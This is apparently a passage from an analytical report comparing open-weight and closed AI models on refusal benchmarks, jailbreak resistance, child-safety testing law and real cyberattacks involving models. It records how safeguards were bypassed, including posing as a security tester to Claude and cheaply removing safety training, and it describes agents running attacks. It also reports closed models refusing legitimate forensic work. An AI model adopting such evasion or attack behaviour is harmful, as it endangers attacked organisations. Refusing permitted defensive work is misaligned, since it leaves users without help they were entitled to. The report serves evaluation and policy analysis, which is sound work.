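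The final score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with refusals counting for more. Suppose refusals count twice as much. A model that refuses everything scores 67 out of 100. One that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones scores about 92, while one that refuses every harmful request but answers only 70% of harmless ones scores 90. The last two score almost the same, but a hospital's security team would find them very different to work with, so it helps buyers to look at the two rates separately.

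### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan measures protection against chemical and biological misuse separately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of results, had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in early December 2026. Its chemical and biological tests cover 54 models and measure how often an attempt to get round a model's safeguards succeeds. An attempt may be a single message or a longer conversation. These are the rates for three closed models released in November:

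| Closed model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three models failed more often on biological requests than on chemical ones, and Google's model failed roughly two to four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates measure how well the safeguards work, not how useful the answers would be to an attacker who got past them.

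Gray Swan also runs competitions in which members of the public attack anonymised models. In the contest that ended on 27 November, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break. The easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron family, at 11.4%. Contestants can invent attacks that a fixed benchmark lacks, but the success rates also depend on their skill and on which models they concentrate on, so the results are less repeatable than benchmark scores.

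*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also fared worst on an independent tracker of how models behave as agents. The tracker appears to be Gray Swan's. Gray Swan measures more than refusals, including how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks, which matters even to users with no harmful purpose.

### Conflicting results for the same model

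The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed Anthropic model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that a slightly weaker model can be more dangerous if it helps anyone who asks.

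Opus 4.7's refusals left the benchmark unfinished, which also limits how well SaferAI could compare its hacking ability with the other model's.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests far more readily than technical tasks, which may explain why SaferAI's result seems to conflict with the refusals CAISI recorded. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the same pattern. It had the second-lowest compliance rate in Arena's test but refused none of the attacks in UK AISI's simulated networks. A model can therefore rank among the most cautious on openly malicious requests and still do advanced offensive work for users who don't reveal bad intentions.

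Anthropic reported a still larger difference between GLM-5.3 and its own models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The result needs independent confirmation because Anthropic chose the attacks and was comparing a competitor's product with its own. Z.ai's previous version of the model also did poorly in SaferAI's test.

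Closed models do not always do well. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get past the safeguards of four closed models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, the closed GPT-5.4 failed more often than the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking.

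*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several closed models and one open-weight model, Qwen3-VL. The models did well on standard benchmarks, but under deliberate attack the worst-case share of safe answers fell below 6%. Those models were all at least a year old by December 2026, and the best closed models have since become much more resistant to attack. Because ordinary and adversarial scores can differ so much, it is still worth asking which kind a developer is quoting.

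### Judge error

An AI judge can miss violations and can flag acceptable answers by mistake. If p is the true violation rate, s the share of violations the judge catches and f the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags, the measured rate is:

s × p + f × (1 − p)

A judge that detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers would measure a true violation rate of 44% as about 40%, which is close enough for most purposes. But it would measure a true rate of 0.5% as 1.4%, and more than two-thirds of the apparent violations would be mistakes. This judge could still detect the gap between Scale's open model and the best closed ones, but it could not reliably rank two closed models that both fail less than 1% of the time.

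Scale's judge recorded violations in fewer than 1% of the answers from each of the two best models, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 1% of their acceptable answers. Those low rates don't show how many real violations it missed. To find out, testers can have experts grade a sample of answers, including many the judge considered safe, without seeing the judge's decisions.

### Secret questions and commercial interests

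Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private but publishes its method, charts and underlying data. The Safety Index relies mostly on public tests. Arena uses real conversations, which adds realism, although its users may make different requests than professional criminals would.

Many of the organisations that publish these comparisons also sell related products or services. Scale tests models for AI developers, companies and governments, so it benefits from findings that models need careful testing. It describes its hacking study in an article about how it does this testing. Gray Swan sells AI security products, so it benefits when buyers worry about weak safeguards.

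The Safety Index has a related problem. Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a list of risks developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from Reflection AI, Scale, Gray Swan and others. Several of these partners release models that the index could rank. Their involvement brings useful expertise and doesn't show that anyone influenced the scores, but an industry group may be slow to add a test that its members' models would fail.

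These interests don't all favour the same kind of model. A company that sells filters for open-weight models may want to show that the models are unsafe without filters but safe enough with them. The organisations have different customers, but all of them find that some widely available open-weight models seldom refuse certain kinds of harmful work. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than any one result.

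### Filters around closed models

Part of the gap comes from differences in the test setup. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply, and runs open-weight models on local machines without any separate filter. The company says it does this because a motivated user would reach the models in these ways.

As with CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, the results are weak evidence of how well developers trained the models themselves to refuse. For example, an open model and a closed one might each comply with 20% of harmful requests. If a filter on the closed service catches 95% of those answers, its users get answers to 1% of harmful requests, while users of the open model get answers to 20%. The open model looks twenty times worse, although the two models comply equally often. Artificial Analysis partly addresses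 this by separating refusals by the API from refusals by the model.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can also add filters. In July 2026 the French developer Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in ordinary language, as The Next Web notes. Testing open models with such a filter would reflect many customers' experience better than testing the models alone. Private copies are best tested without one, since their users have no reason to install a filter that blocks their own requests.

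### Refusal scores and removable safeguards

A refusal score for an open-weight model matters mainly to the many users who run unaltered copies. A school that hosts an open model wants it to refuse a pupil who asks for help with fraud, and a company wants its coding agent to refuse an employee who tries to misuse it. Judging by Arena's results, Inkling 2 Small would suit both better than M3.1 Flash, other things being equal.

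Refusal scores are a poor way to compare the risk that two open models pose in the hands of a determined attacker, who can remove the refusals. Once they are removed, a model that complied with 4% of harmful requests may comply as often as one that complied with 44%, and the more capable of the two is then more dangerous. Ranking open models by refusal rate can therefore place the most dangerous model among the safest.

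FAR.AI's measure, the cost of getting past the safeguards, suits open-weight models better than a percentage does. Testers would have to count the cheapest route, including fine-tuning. Researchers removed the safety training of an older Meta model for less than $200, so even a model that resisted every known jailbreak might be cheap to defeat. A high cost would be informative only if testers had seriously tried to alter the model.

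Oathout and colleagues argue that having closed models refuse basic security questions achieves little, since attackers will go to a more permissive model. The argument is persuasive for help that open models already give competently. It does not justify loosening safeguards on abilities that only the best closed models have, because refusals can still deny attackers help they could not get elsewhere.

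## Child-safety testing and its legal limits

Testers can measure a model's knowledge of biology or hacking by removing its refusals and grading its answers. They generally can't do this for sexual images of children, because a successful test would produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make or possess in most countries. Developers instead report how often a model refuses such requests and how they cleaned its training data, but publish almost nothing about what the model could produce.

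### The harms and the models they involve

"Child safety" covers sexual content involving minors, help for adults who want to groom or extort a child, and unsafe conversations between a model and a child.

| Harm | Text models | Image and video models | Legal risk for testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Can write it | The main concern, because the output can be CSAM | High for images, usually lower for text |
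| Help with grooming or extortion | The main concern | Can supply images for blackmail | Usually lower for text, though British law bans some written guidance |
| Unsafe conversations with child users | The main concern | Little direct role | Usually lower, since the test needs no images |

OpenAI's gpt-oss handles only text, so it cannot make abusive images, but a text model can still give harmful advice. CHILD USA, an American legal research group, includes instructions for grooming and silencing victims among the harms it wants the law to address. Text models can also contribute indirectly, and Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reports that developers have few meaningful protections against people using coding models to build tools that make abusive images, or using agents to automate sexual extortion.

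Whether a conversation is unsafe depends heavily on the product around the model, such as its age checks and the character the model plays. A British minister said that the government had taken powers in 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under online safety law, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Such a law can impose duties on a company that offers an open-weight model as a chatbot, but it does little to protect a child who talks to a copy on a home computer.

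### The position in the United States

According to *Safety by Design*, a Thorn progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), US federal law forbids creating or attempting to create CSAM even to test a safety system, and Meta says this limits its red-teaming. Because the law covers attempts, a tester who deliberately asks an image model for illegal output might commit an offence even if the model refuses, so the law can discourage refusal tests as well as capability tests. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states to clarify when an attempt becomes a crime and to protect people who work on prevention in good faith.

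The law on wholly synthetic images adds to the uncertainty. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on child pornography made without real children. A later statute, section 1466A, covers computer-generated images only if they meet the legal standard for obscenity, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*. Whether an image is criminal under that statute therefore depends partly on its content, which a tester learns only after the model has made it.

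Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to create a safe harbour that would legally protect companies that test their models responsibly. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the proposal. Newser quotes her comparison with cybersecurity, where the Justice Department moved in 2022 to protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed such a law.

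The comparison with cybersecurity is useful but incomplete, because testing for CSAM can produce material that is illegal to keep, while finding a software flaw usually does not. A safe harbour would therefore need rules on who may see the output and when they must destroy it. It would help only developers who want to test. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports the change in the law but expresses doubt that xAI, whose Grok model prompted Pfefferkorn's call for hearings, is much interested in making its model safer.

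Developers may also face liability for what other people generate with their models. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold (2026) describe legal risks for company representatives, developers and researchers who provide a model, and argue that targeted precautions can reduce them.

### The British testing defence

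British law created a similar problem. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing whether a model could produce CSAM. On 12 November 2025, the government proposed to let authorised bodies run such tests. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed.

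The proposal is now law, but the legal defence for testers does not seem to exist yet. The Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Its section on testing came into force on 29 June, according to the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). That section only lets a minister create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve, and then authorise particular testers. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have made the regulations or named a tester.

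Official statements can make the scheme sound further along than it is. In June 2026, a minister told Parliament that the government had "legislated to enable authorised safety testers" to test generative models, according to UK Parliament's *Internet* (2026). The statement is accurate, but a developer that relied on it to begin testing could still be committing a crime.

The regulations could protect testing whether a technology can be used to create prohibited material. They could also protect investigating whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose, which would cover altered copies of open-weight models. The listed offences include possessing written guidance on abusing children, so the defence could extend to text models. Ministers may charge fees, attach conditions, suspend an authorisation and create fines for testers who break the rules. The government has promised a group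 of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing.

Open weights would simplify authorised testing in one respect, because a body such as the IWF could run the model on its own isolated machines. With a closed model, the developer's computers would generate the illegal material, so the developer would probably need authorisation too.

The scheme does not require developers to have their models tested. Rani Govender of the British children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Baroness Kidron and three other members of the House of Lords proposed a compulsory risk assessment for online services, including language models, in an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, but the Act does not include their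 proposed section. The section applied to providers of online services, so it might not have covered a developer that only publishes weights. When asked about a legal requirement to test, the junior technology minister, Narayan (2026), ruled nothing out but made no commitment in *Artificial Intelligence*.

The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model to generate such images would commit the offence, but the company that published the original model would not. A website that unknowingly hosts the altered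 model is not liable if it removes the model promptly after finding out.

Even a working defence would solve only part of the problem. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* warns that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, and mentions open-weight models run locally as a particular concern.

### What developers do instead

AISI describes the methods most companies have relied on as indirect and imperfect. The most common is the refusal test. Google told Thorn that it had written more than 19,000 test prompts covering text, images, video and audio, and had evaluated more than 700,000 responses in 2024, but it did not say how many of the responses were unsafe. Mistral said it runs automated tests on its text and multimodal models. Meta looks for "CSAM-adjacent violations", which presumably means output that breaks its rules without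 being illegal to create. Testing for such output gives only indirect evidence of whether a model would produce illegal material.

In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, the Tech Coalition, an industry group, recommends realistic testing in several languages, within the law. Anthropic has its own child-safety experts and commissions tests from outside ones. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to work with law enforcement, where possible, to test models legally before hosting them.

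Classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, can check what users send to a service and what the model returns. Services also compare uploads with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images. These systems protect only hosted models. Anthropic said it found 859 instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in content sent to its models, and it reported all of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that runs the CyberTipline for such reports.

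Developers also try to keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of training data. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found CSAM in a major AI training dataset, according to the notes to Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*. Google said that in 2025 it found instances while preparing data for training and reported them to NCMEC. Meta said it filters the data for all its Llama models, except sources that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms with standard protections.

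Portnoff and Simpson report that Mistral said it had checked 100% of its datasets for abuse material, but according to a footnote, the figure refers to its filtering of adult content in general. Thorn says general filters are not enough and recommends specialised tools and expert review.

Image models can combine things they learned separately, so even successfully filtering abuse images out of the training data does not guarantee that a model can't produce new ones. The principles that Thorn helped write therefore also call for developers to address datasets that contain both depictions of children and adult sexual content.

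Filtering is also likely to be less durable here than in biology. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, an attacker had to assemble specialised scientific text to restore what the filter had removed. Offenders often already have abuse images, and according to the British factsheet, some use them to train off-the-shelf models. Filtering is still worthwhile because it keeps developers from training on records of real children's abuse and makes the unaltered model safer.

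### Who sets the standards

The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human launched the Safety by Design principles, which cover the development, release and maintenance of a model, in April 2024. The 2025 progress report lists 11 companies that committed to them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI, which have all released open weights. The list doesn't include Reflection AI or any Chinese developer, such as the makers of the GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen models. These companies may have comparable rules of their own, or may have joined since.

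Companies that signed the commitments did not have to run a common test. They could answer Thorn's survey or point to transparency reports they had already published, and Thorn audited neither. Thorn published an analysis of unmet commitments only for companies that agreed to one. It found no unmet commitment on stress-testing at Mistral, but the entries for Google, Meta and OpenAI contain no such analysis.

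The progress reports therefore describe the companies' activity more than its results. Anthropic said it had tested all its deployed models for these risks, Google counted prompts and responses, and OpenAI described a process that applies to all its models. None of the three gave Thorn a failure rate. Thorn credits the participating companies with blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, but nobody can count the attempts made on private copies of open-weight models.

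Thorn argues that companies releasing open weights must carry over the safeguards they use for closed models, including clean training data, user reporting and documented misuse testing. It also wants them to fund research on protections that withstand later changes to the model. These demands are reasonable, though the experiments on tamper resistance suggest that developers can't yet build such protections reliably.

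The IWF and NCMEC receive reports of abuse material, so they know what offenders are making. The IWF also expects to become an authorised tester. IWF (2025) noted that a tester could commit an offence by inadvertently producing criminal images, so the IWF has needed the change in the law.

More formal standards are being developed. On 17 December, Thorn (2025) announced a voluntary protocol, written with AISI, that advises developers and the platforms that host their models. An international standard based on Safety by Design went to a ballot of the engineering body IEEE after a vote in September 2025. Thorn also says it helped persuade the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. CSAM is not among the Code's four specified risks, so Thorn is probably referring to the additional risks that companies must identify themselves.

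### Published results for open-weight models

The gpt-oss model card contains some of the clearest published figures. OpenAI used an AI grader to measure how often each model avoided an unsafe answer to requests for sexual content involving minors:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini (closed) | GPT-4o (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | 100% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Harder conversations, often with several turns | 96.7% | 86.6% | 86.2% | 93.9% |

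The harder test is more informative because OpenAI's recent models do almost perfectly on the standard one. The smaller open model gave unsafe answers in 13.4% of the harder conversations, about four times the larger model's 3.3%. OpenAI did not give the number of conversations. If there were 100, the margin of error on the smaller model's score would be about seven percentage points (1.96 × √(0.866 × 0.134 / 100) ≈ 0.067). The gap between the two open models would then be unlikely to be chance, but the smaller model's near tie with o4-mini would be weak evidence that they are equally safe.

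These figures cover only part of child safety. The model card has no separate category for grooming, extortion or conversations with child users. According to the card, OpenAI did not train the models' written reasoning to follow its content policies, and it tells developers not to show that reasoning to users without filtering it. This warning matters for products aimed at children.

Few other results are available. CAREBench covers at least one open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Z.ai and Meta announced GLM-5.2 and Muse Spark Open without child-safety figures, though their model cards or later reports may contain some. No authorised tester appears to have published a direct test of whether an open-weight image model can produce CSAM, which is unsurprising while testers still lack the British legal defence.

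### Why weapons thresholds fit badly

A model can make abusive images without reaching the unusual level of ability at which capability thresholds assume it becomes dangerous. Pfefferkorn's 2024 paper *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* states that image models trained on explicit material could produce realistic new images on consumer hardware. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* adds that generating content at scale takes little technical expertise.

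A threshold for child sexual abuse imagery would catch either almost every image model or almost none, depending on how it was defined. If it covered any model that could be made to produce such images, most capable image models would probably cross it. Most new models would fall below a threshold based, like the biological ones, on whether a model helps offenders significantly more than existing tools do, because those tools are already good enough. Under the second definition, a developer could release a model with no protections and correctly report that it added little marginal risk.

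OpenAI ran its worst-case tests of gpt-oss on the larger model. This makes sense for weapons risks, where a more capable model is more dangerous. But the smaller model performed worse in tests on sexual content involving minors, and it runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. A developer that tests only its most capable model for child safety may miss the one that is less safe and easier to run.

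OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning covered biology and hacking but not child safety. A similar test for written abuse material would probably reveal little, since the version without refusals already complied with almost every unsafe request. A developer who ran such a test on an image model would risk breaking the law to confirm what offenders have already shown to be possible.

Some of the harms still depend on how capable the model is. A more capable agent could manipulate a child more convincingly, hold conversations in more languages or extort many victims at once. A developer could set a threshold for such automation and test for it using only text and simulated victims. For images, it makes more sense to set minimum requirements for every release, whatever the model's size. Developers could document how they cleaned the training data, publish failure rates for each model they release,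 and let a legally protected specialist test each model before release.

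## Evidence of misuse after release

The hacking tests suggest that by 2026 an attacker could use a downloaded model to break into a weakly defended network, and that the model would seldom refuse. Investigators have documented real attacks involving open-weight models, but the models usually played a smaller part in them. The known cases mostly involve hacking, apart from those in which offenders use altered image models to make child abuse images. These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample because nobody can monitor how people use published weights.

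### How investigators learn which model an attacker used

The developer of a closed model can study misuse in its own records. Anthropic scores the risk of accounts on its services based on who the user appears to be, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and what damage resulted or could have resulted. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records for copies that run elsewhere, so it can't measure the model's contribution even when it hears about an attack.

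Outsiders have to rely on what attackers leave behind, such as malware that contains a model's name, an unsecured server, or code that shows signs of being written by AI.

Even a victim with detailed logs may be unable to identify the model used in an attack. Hugging Face recovered more than 17,000 recorded events from the July 2026 attack on its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two of its own models were responsible (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). If the attacker had been running downloaded weights, Hugging Face might never have identified the model.

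Official summaries have the same gaps. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 26-09* (2026), a monthly overview from the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, draws on 385 reports, all public, so it cannot include attacks that nobody has publicly reported.

### LAMEHUG and PromptLock

*APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a report by Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, describes LAMEHUG, malware that reached government bodies in emails posing as messages from a ministry. LAMEHUG used a language model to turn plain-language descriptions into commands that gathered information about the infected computer and copied documents from it. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

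The LameHug malware generates commands using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes it as the first malware known to query language models during an attack. Google separately saw APT28 using LameHug in June 2025.

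LAMEHUG is good evidence that a state-backed group used an open-weight model, but weak evidence that open weights made the attack possible. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so the host could in principle have spotted and blocked the requests. The model's task of generating commands was also fairly simple, and programmers can write such commands into malware themselves. IBM's security researchers suggested that using a model could let attackers change tactics without sending new malware and might make them harder to detect. CERT-UA did not report whether the generated commands worked better than fixed ones would have.

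A month later, the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment. ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* reported that PromptLock ran gpt-oss-20b locally. OpenAI had released that model earlier the same month, so criminals appeared to have adopted it within weeks.

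ESET learned two days later that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Doctoral student Md Raz and his colleagues had built it to show that language models could carry out a complete attack for someone who can't program. The confusion began when they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

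PromptLock therefore demonstrates a capability, as the tests do, and is not a case of misuse. The OECD's AI incident monitor still lists it. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) makes clear that the prototype caused no harm, but someone who counted only entries or early headlines would include an attack that never happened.

### Attacks reported in 2026

The most detailed case from 2026 comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. On 30 July it described a Chinese-speaking attacker who had used a DeepSeek model as an autonomous agent. The agent chose targets, looked for known flaws and tried to exploit them. It also accidentally put the attacker's files on the open internet, which let the researchers read its instructions and logs.

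The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, some through the agent and some by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, but these successes came from the manual attacks. The agent's attacks failed because of how the targets were set up, and Unit 42 thinks they would have worked on targets with weaker settings. It also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes.

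This attacker also used DeepSeek through the developer's own online service. DeepSeek could presumably have examined the requests and closed the account, as the developer of a closed model could. The case is therefore better evidence about the safeguards on DeepSeek's service than about the publication of its weights, although a banned attacker could have moved to another host or a private copy.

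The attacker had also set up two American coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that the attacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive. That is plausible, but the researchers also found signs that the attacker had used Codex in folders for developing attacks, and they call the overlap between those folders and the successful campaigns notable. A closed model may therefore have helped with the part of the campaign that worked, although there were no Codex chat logs on the server.

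The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 claims more broadly that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a republished Bloomberg story from August. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers using DeepSeek at several stages of their attacks. One group used it to write attack code and another to map a company's internet domains. A third used a Chinese model, which the researchers said was probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system.

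A comparison of attack numbers before and after the groups adopted AI can't establish that AI caused the increase. The groups may also have hired more people or received new orders, and TeamT5 may have become better at spotting their attacks. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter nevertheless treated AI as the cause, summarising the finding as hackers being "now able to launch more than twice the number" of attacks. A comparison with similar groups that had not adopted AI would be more convincing, but TeamT5 does not appear to have published one.

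In other cases, investigators could tell that an attacker had used AI but not which model. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a spying group that the security company Bitdefender named SilkParasite. The group targeted Central Asian governments with seven families of malware, five of them previously undocumented. Bitdefender suspected AI help partly because the code contained leftover test functions and placeholder keys. Two of the programs also had the same overall design in different programming languages, as if a model had written both from one specification. Bitdefender conceded that this similarity wasn't conclusive.

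Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who had an attack for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google was highly confident that AI had helped, because the code included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, but could not identify the model they had used.

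Criminals' descriptions of their tools can be unreliable. Xanthorox's sellers advertised it to criminals as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial services.

### Attacks with closed models

Attackers have used closed models for many of the same purposes, sometimes with more success.

| User | Closed model | Use | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-backed hackers, 2025 | Claude | Attacks on about 30 organisations, mostly without human direction | Anthropic |
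| Slime22, a hacking group | Claude | Moving through a Taiwanese technology company's systems after breaking in | TeamT5 |
| A company that sells hacking software | ChatGPT | Help with decrypting messages during an attack on a Western think tank | CyCraft, a security firm, from screenshots on a public shared drive |
| The makers of PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones | Gemini | Operating infected phones | ESET, then Google |

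These cases show that safeguards on a closed service can fail. Slime22 got past Claude's safeguards by posing as an engineer doing a security test. Infosecurity Magazine also reported that a criminal had used Claude to develop and distribute several versions of ransomware, the offence that PromptLock only simulated.

Closed developers can at least respond, as Google did when it disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY.

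### How under-detection distorts the comparison

The number of known cases depends on how often people misuse a model and on how often somebody notices. Suppose attackers use closed models in 1,000 attacks and open-weight models in another 1,000. Closed developers notice one attack in ten, while outside investigators identify the open-weight model in one attack out of 200. The public record would then contain 100 closed-model cases and five open-model cases, and closed models would look twenty times as popular with attackers. In general:

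known open cases ÷ known closed cases = (open attacks ÷ closed attacks) × (open detection rate ÷ closed detection rate)

Nobody knows what fraction of open-weight model misuse is detected, so the total number of cases can't be estimated from the known ones. An absence of known cases is also weak evidence that a model hasn't been misused. If each attack had a 1 in 200 chance of being detected, 100 attacks with a particular model would all go undetected about 61% of the time (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61).

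The record of misuse is unrepresentative as well as incomplete. Developers of closed models can see requests that their models refused, while investigators of open-weight models mostly see attacks that reached a victim. Investigators also catch careless attackers more easily. A mistake exposed the attacker in the Unit 42 case, and a more careful one running a private copy of a model might have had better results and gone unnoticed. Attackers who use open-weight models may therefore look less competent than they are.

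Some biases make open-weight models look worse. TeamT5 studies Chinese hackers, who have easy access to Chinese models, so its findings don't describe attackers everywhere. Open-weight models are also widely used. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. With so many users, some misuse would be likely even if the rate were very low.

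The detection rate may also be changing. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If so, misuse could be growing even if the number of known cases stays steady.

### How the cases compare with the tests

The known attacks fit the test results in some respects. DeepSeek's agent could find promising targets but failed against systems whose settings blocked its methods, and results from AISI's ranges also suggest that even modest defences matter. Attacks like those in the ExploitBench threat model are now happening too. According to *Google*, a news story by Mancini (2026) for The Hill, Google warned in November that attackers use AI to study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes and build an attack on it, all without human involvement. John Hultquist, a Google analyst, added that the attackers rely on speed and scale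 more than on new methods. The story doesn't include the number of attackers who used open-weight models.

The tests are less useful for predicting which model attackers will choose. Kimi K3 was more capable than DeepSeek's models, but TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving it by August and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. Hackers preferred DeepSeek for its low cost and weak safeguards. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* quotes OpenAI's Sasha Baker as saying that mid-level models can already give attackers a meaningful advantage. An evaluation that reports only the best model's highest score could miss the model that attackers use.

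Private fine-tuning, the danger that OpenAI simulated with gpt-oss, has hardly appeared in public reports of hacking. The attackers in the LAMEHUG and Unit 42 cases used hosted models, and neither account mentions altered weights. Attackers may not have needed to alter models that already did what they asked. But private fine-tuning is also the activity investigators are least likely to see, so public reports are weak evidence of how common it is.

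The most capable open models may be too new to have a record of misuse. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, the president of OpenAI, predicted that an open-weight model due at the end of August would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He apparently meant GLM-5.3, which later completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No public report seems to have tied GLM-5.3 to a real attack by early December, 14 weeks after its weights became public. His prediction could still be right, because reports take time. Unit 42, for example, published its findings 12 weeks after the agent session it described in most detail.

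### Defensive use

The net effect of open-weight models also depends on how much they help defenders. Hugging Face's investigation is the best-documented example. The company used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from its logs and ran the forensic analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the company did not have to send the stolen passwords and keys in the logs outside its systems.

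Unlike most of the attack cases, this one includes a comparison with closed models, which had refused the work, so the open-weight model clearly made a difference. But this is a single case at a company with unusual expertise and plenty of computing power. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model before an attack, which a small firm may not be able to do.

ORF Middle East, a think tank, points out that only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the American models that are best at hacking, and that nobody drawing up such a list can anticipate who will be attacked next. It argues that for most countries and companies, open-weight models may be the only realistic basis for AI defence in the near term. Moonshot AI similarly claims, in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, that open models let more organisations check their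 own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Moonshot has a commercial interest in this argument and offered no count of flaws found or fixed.

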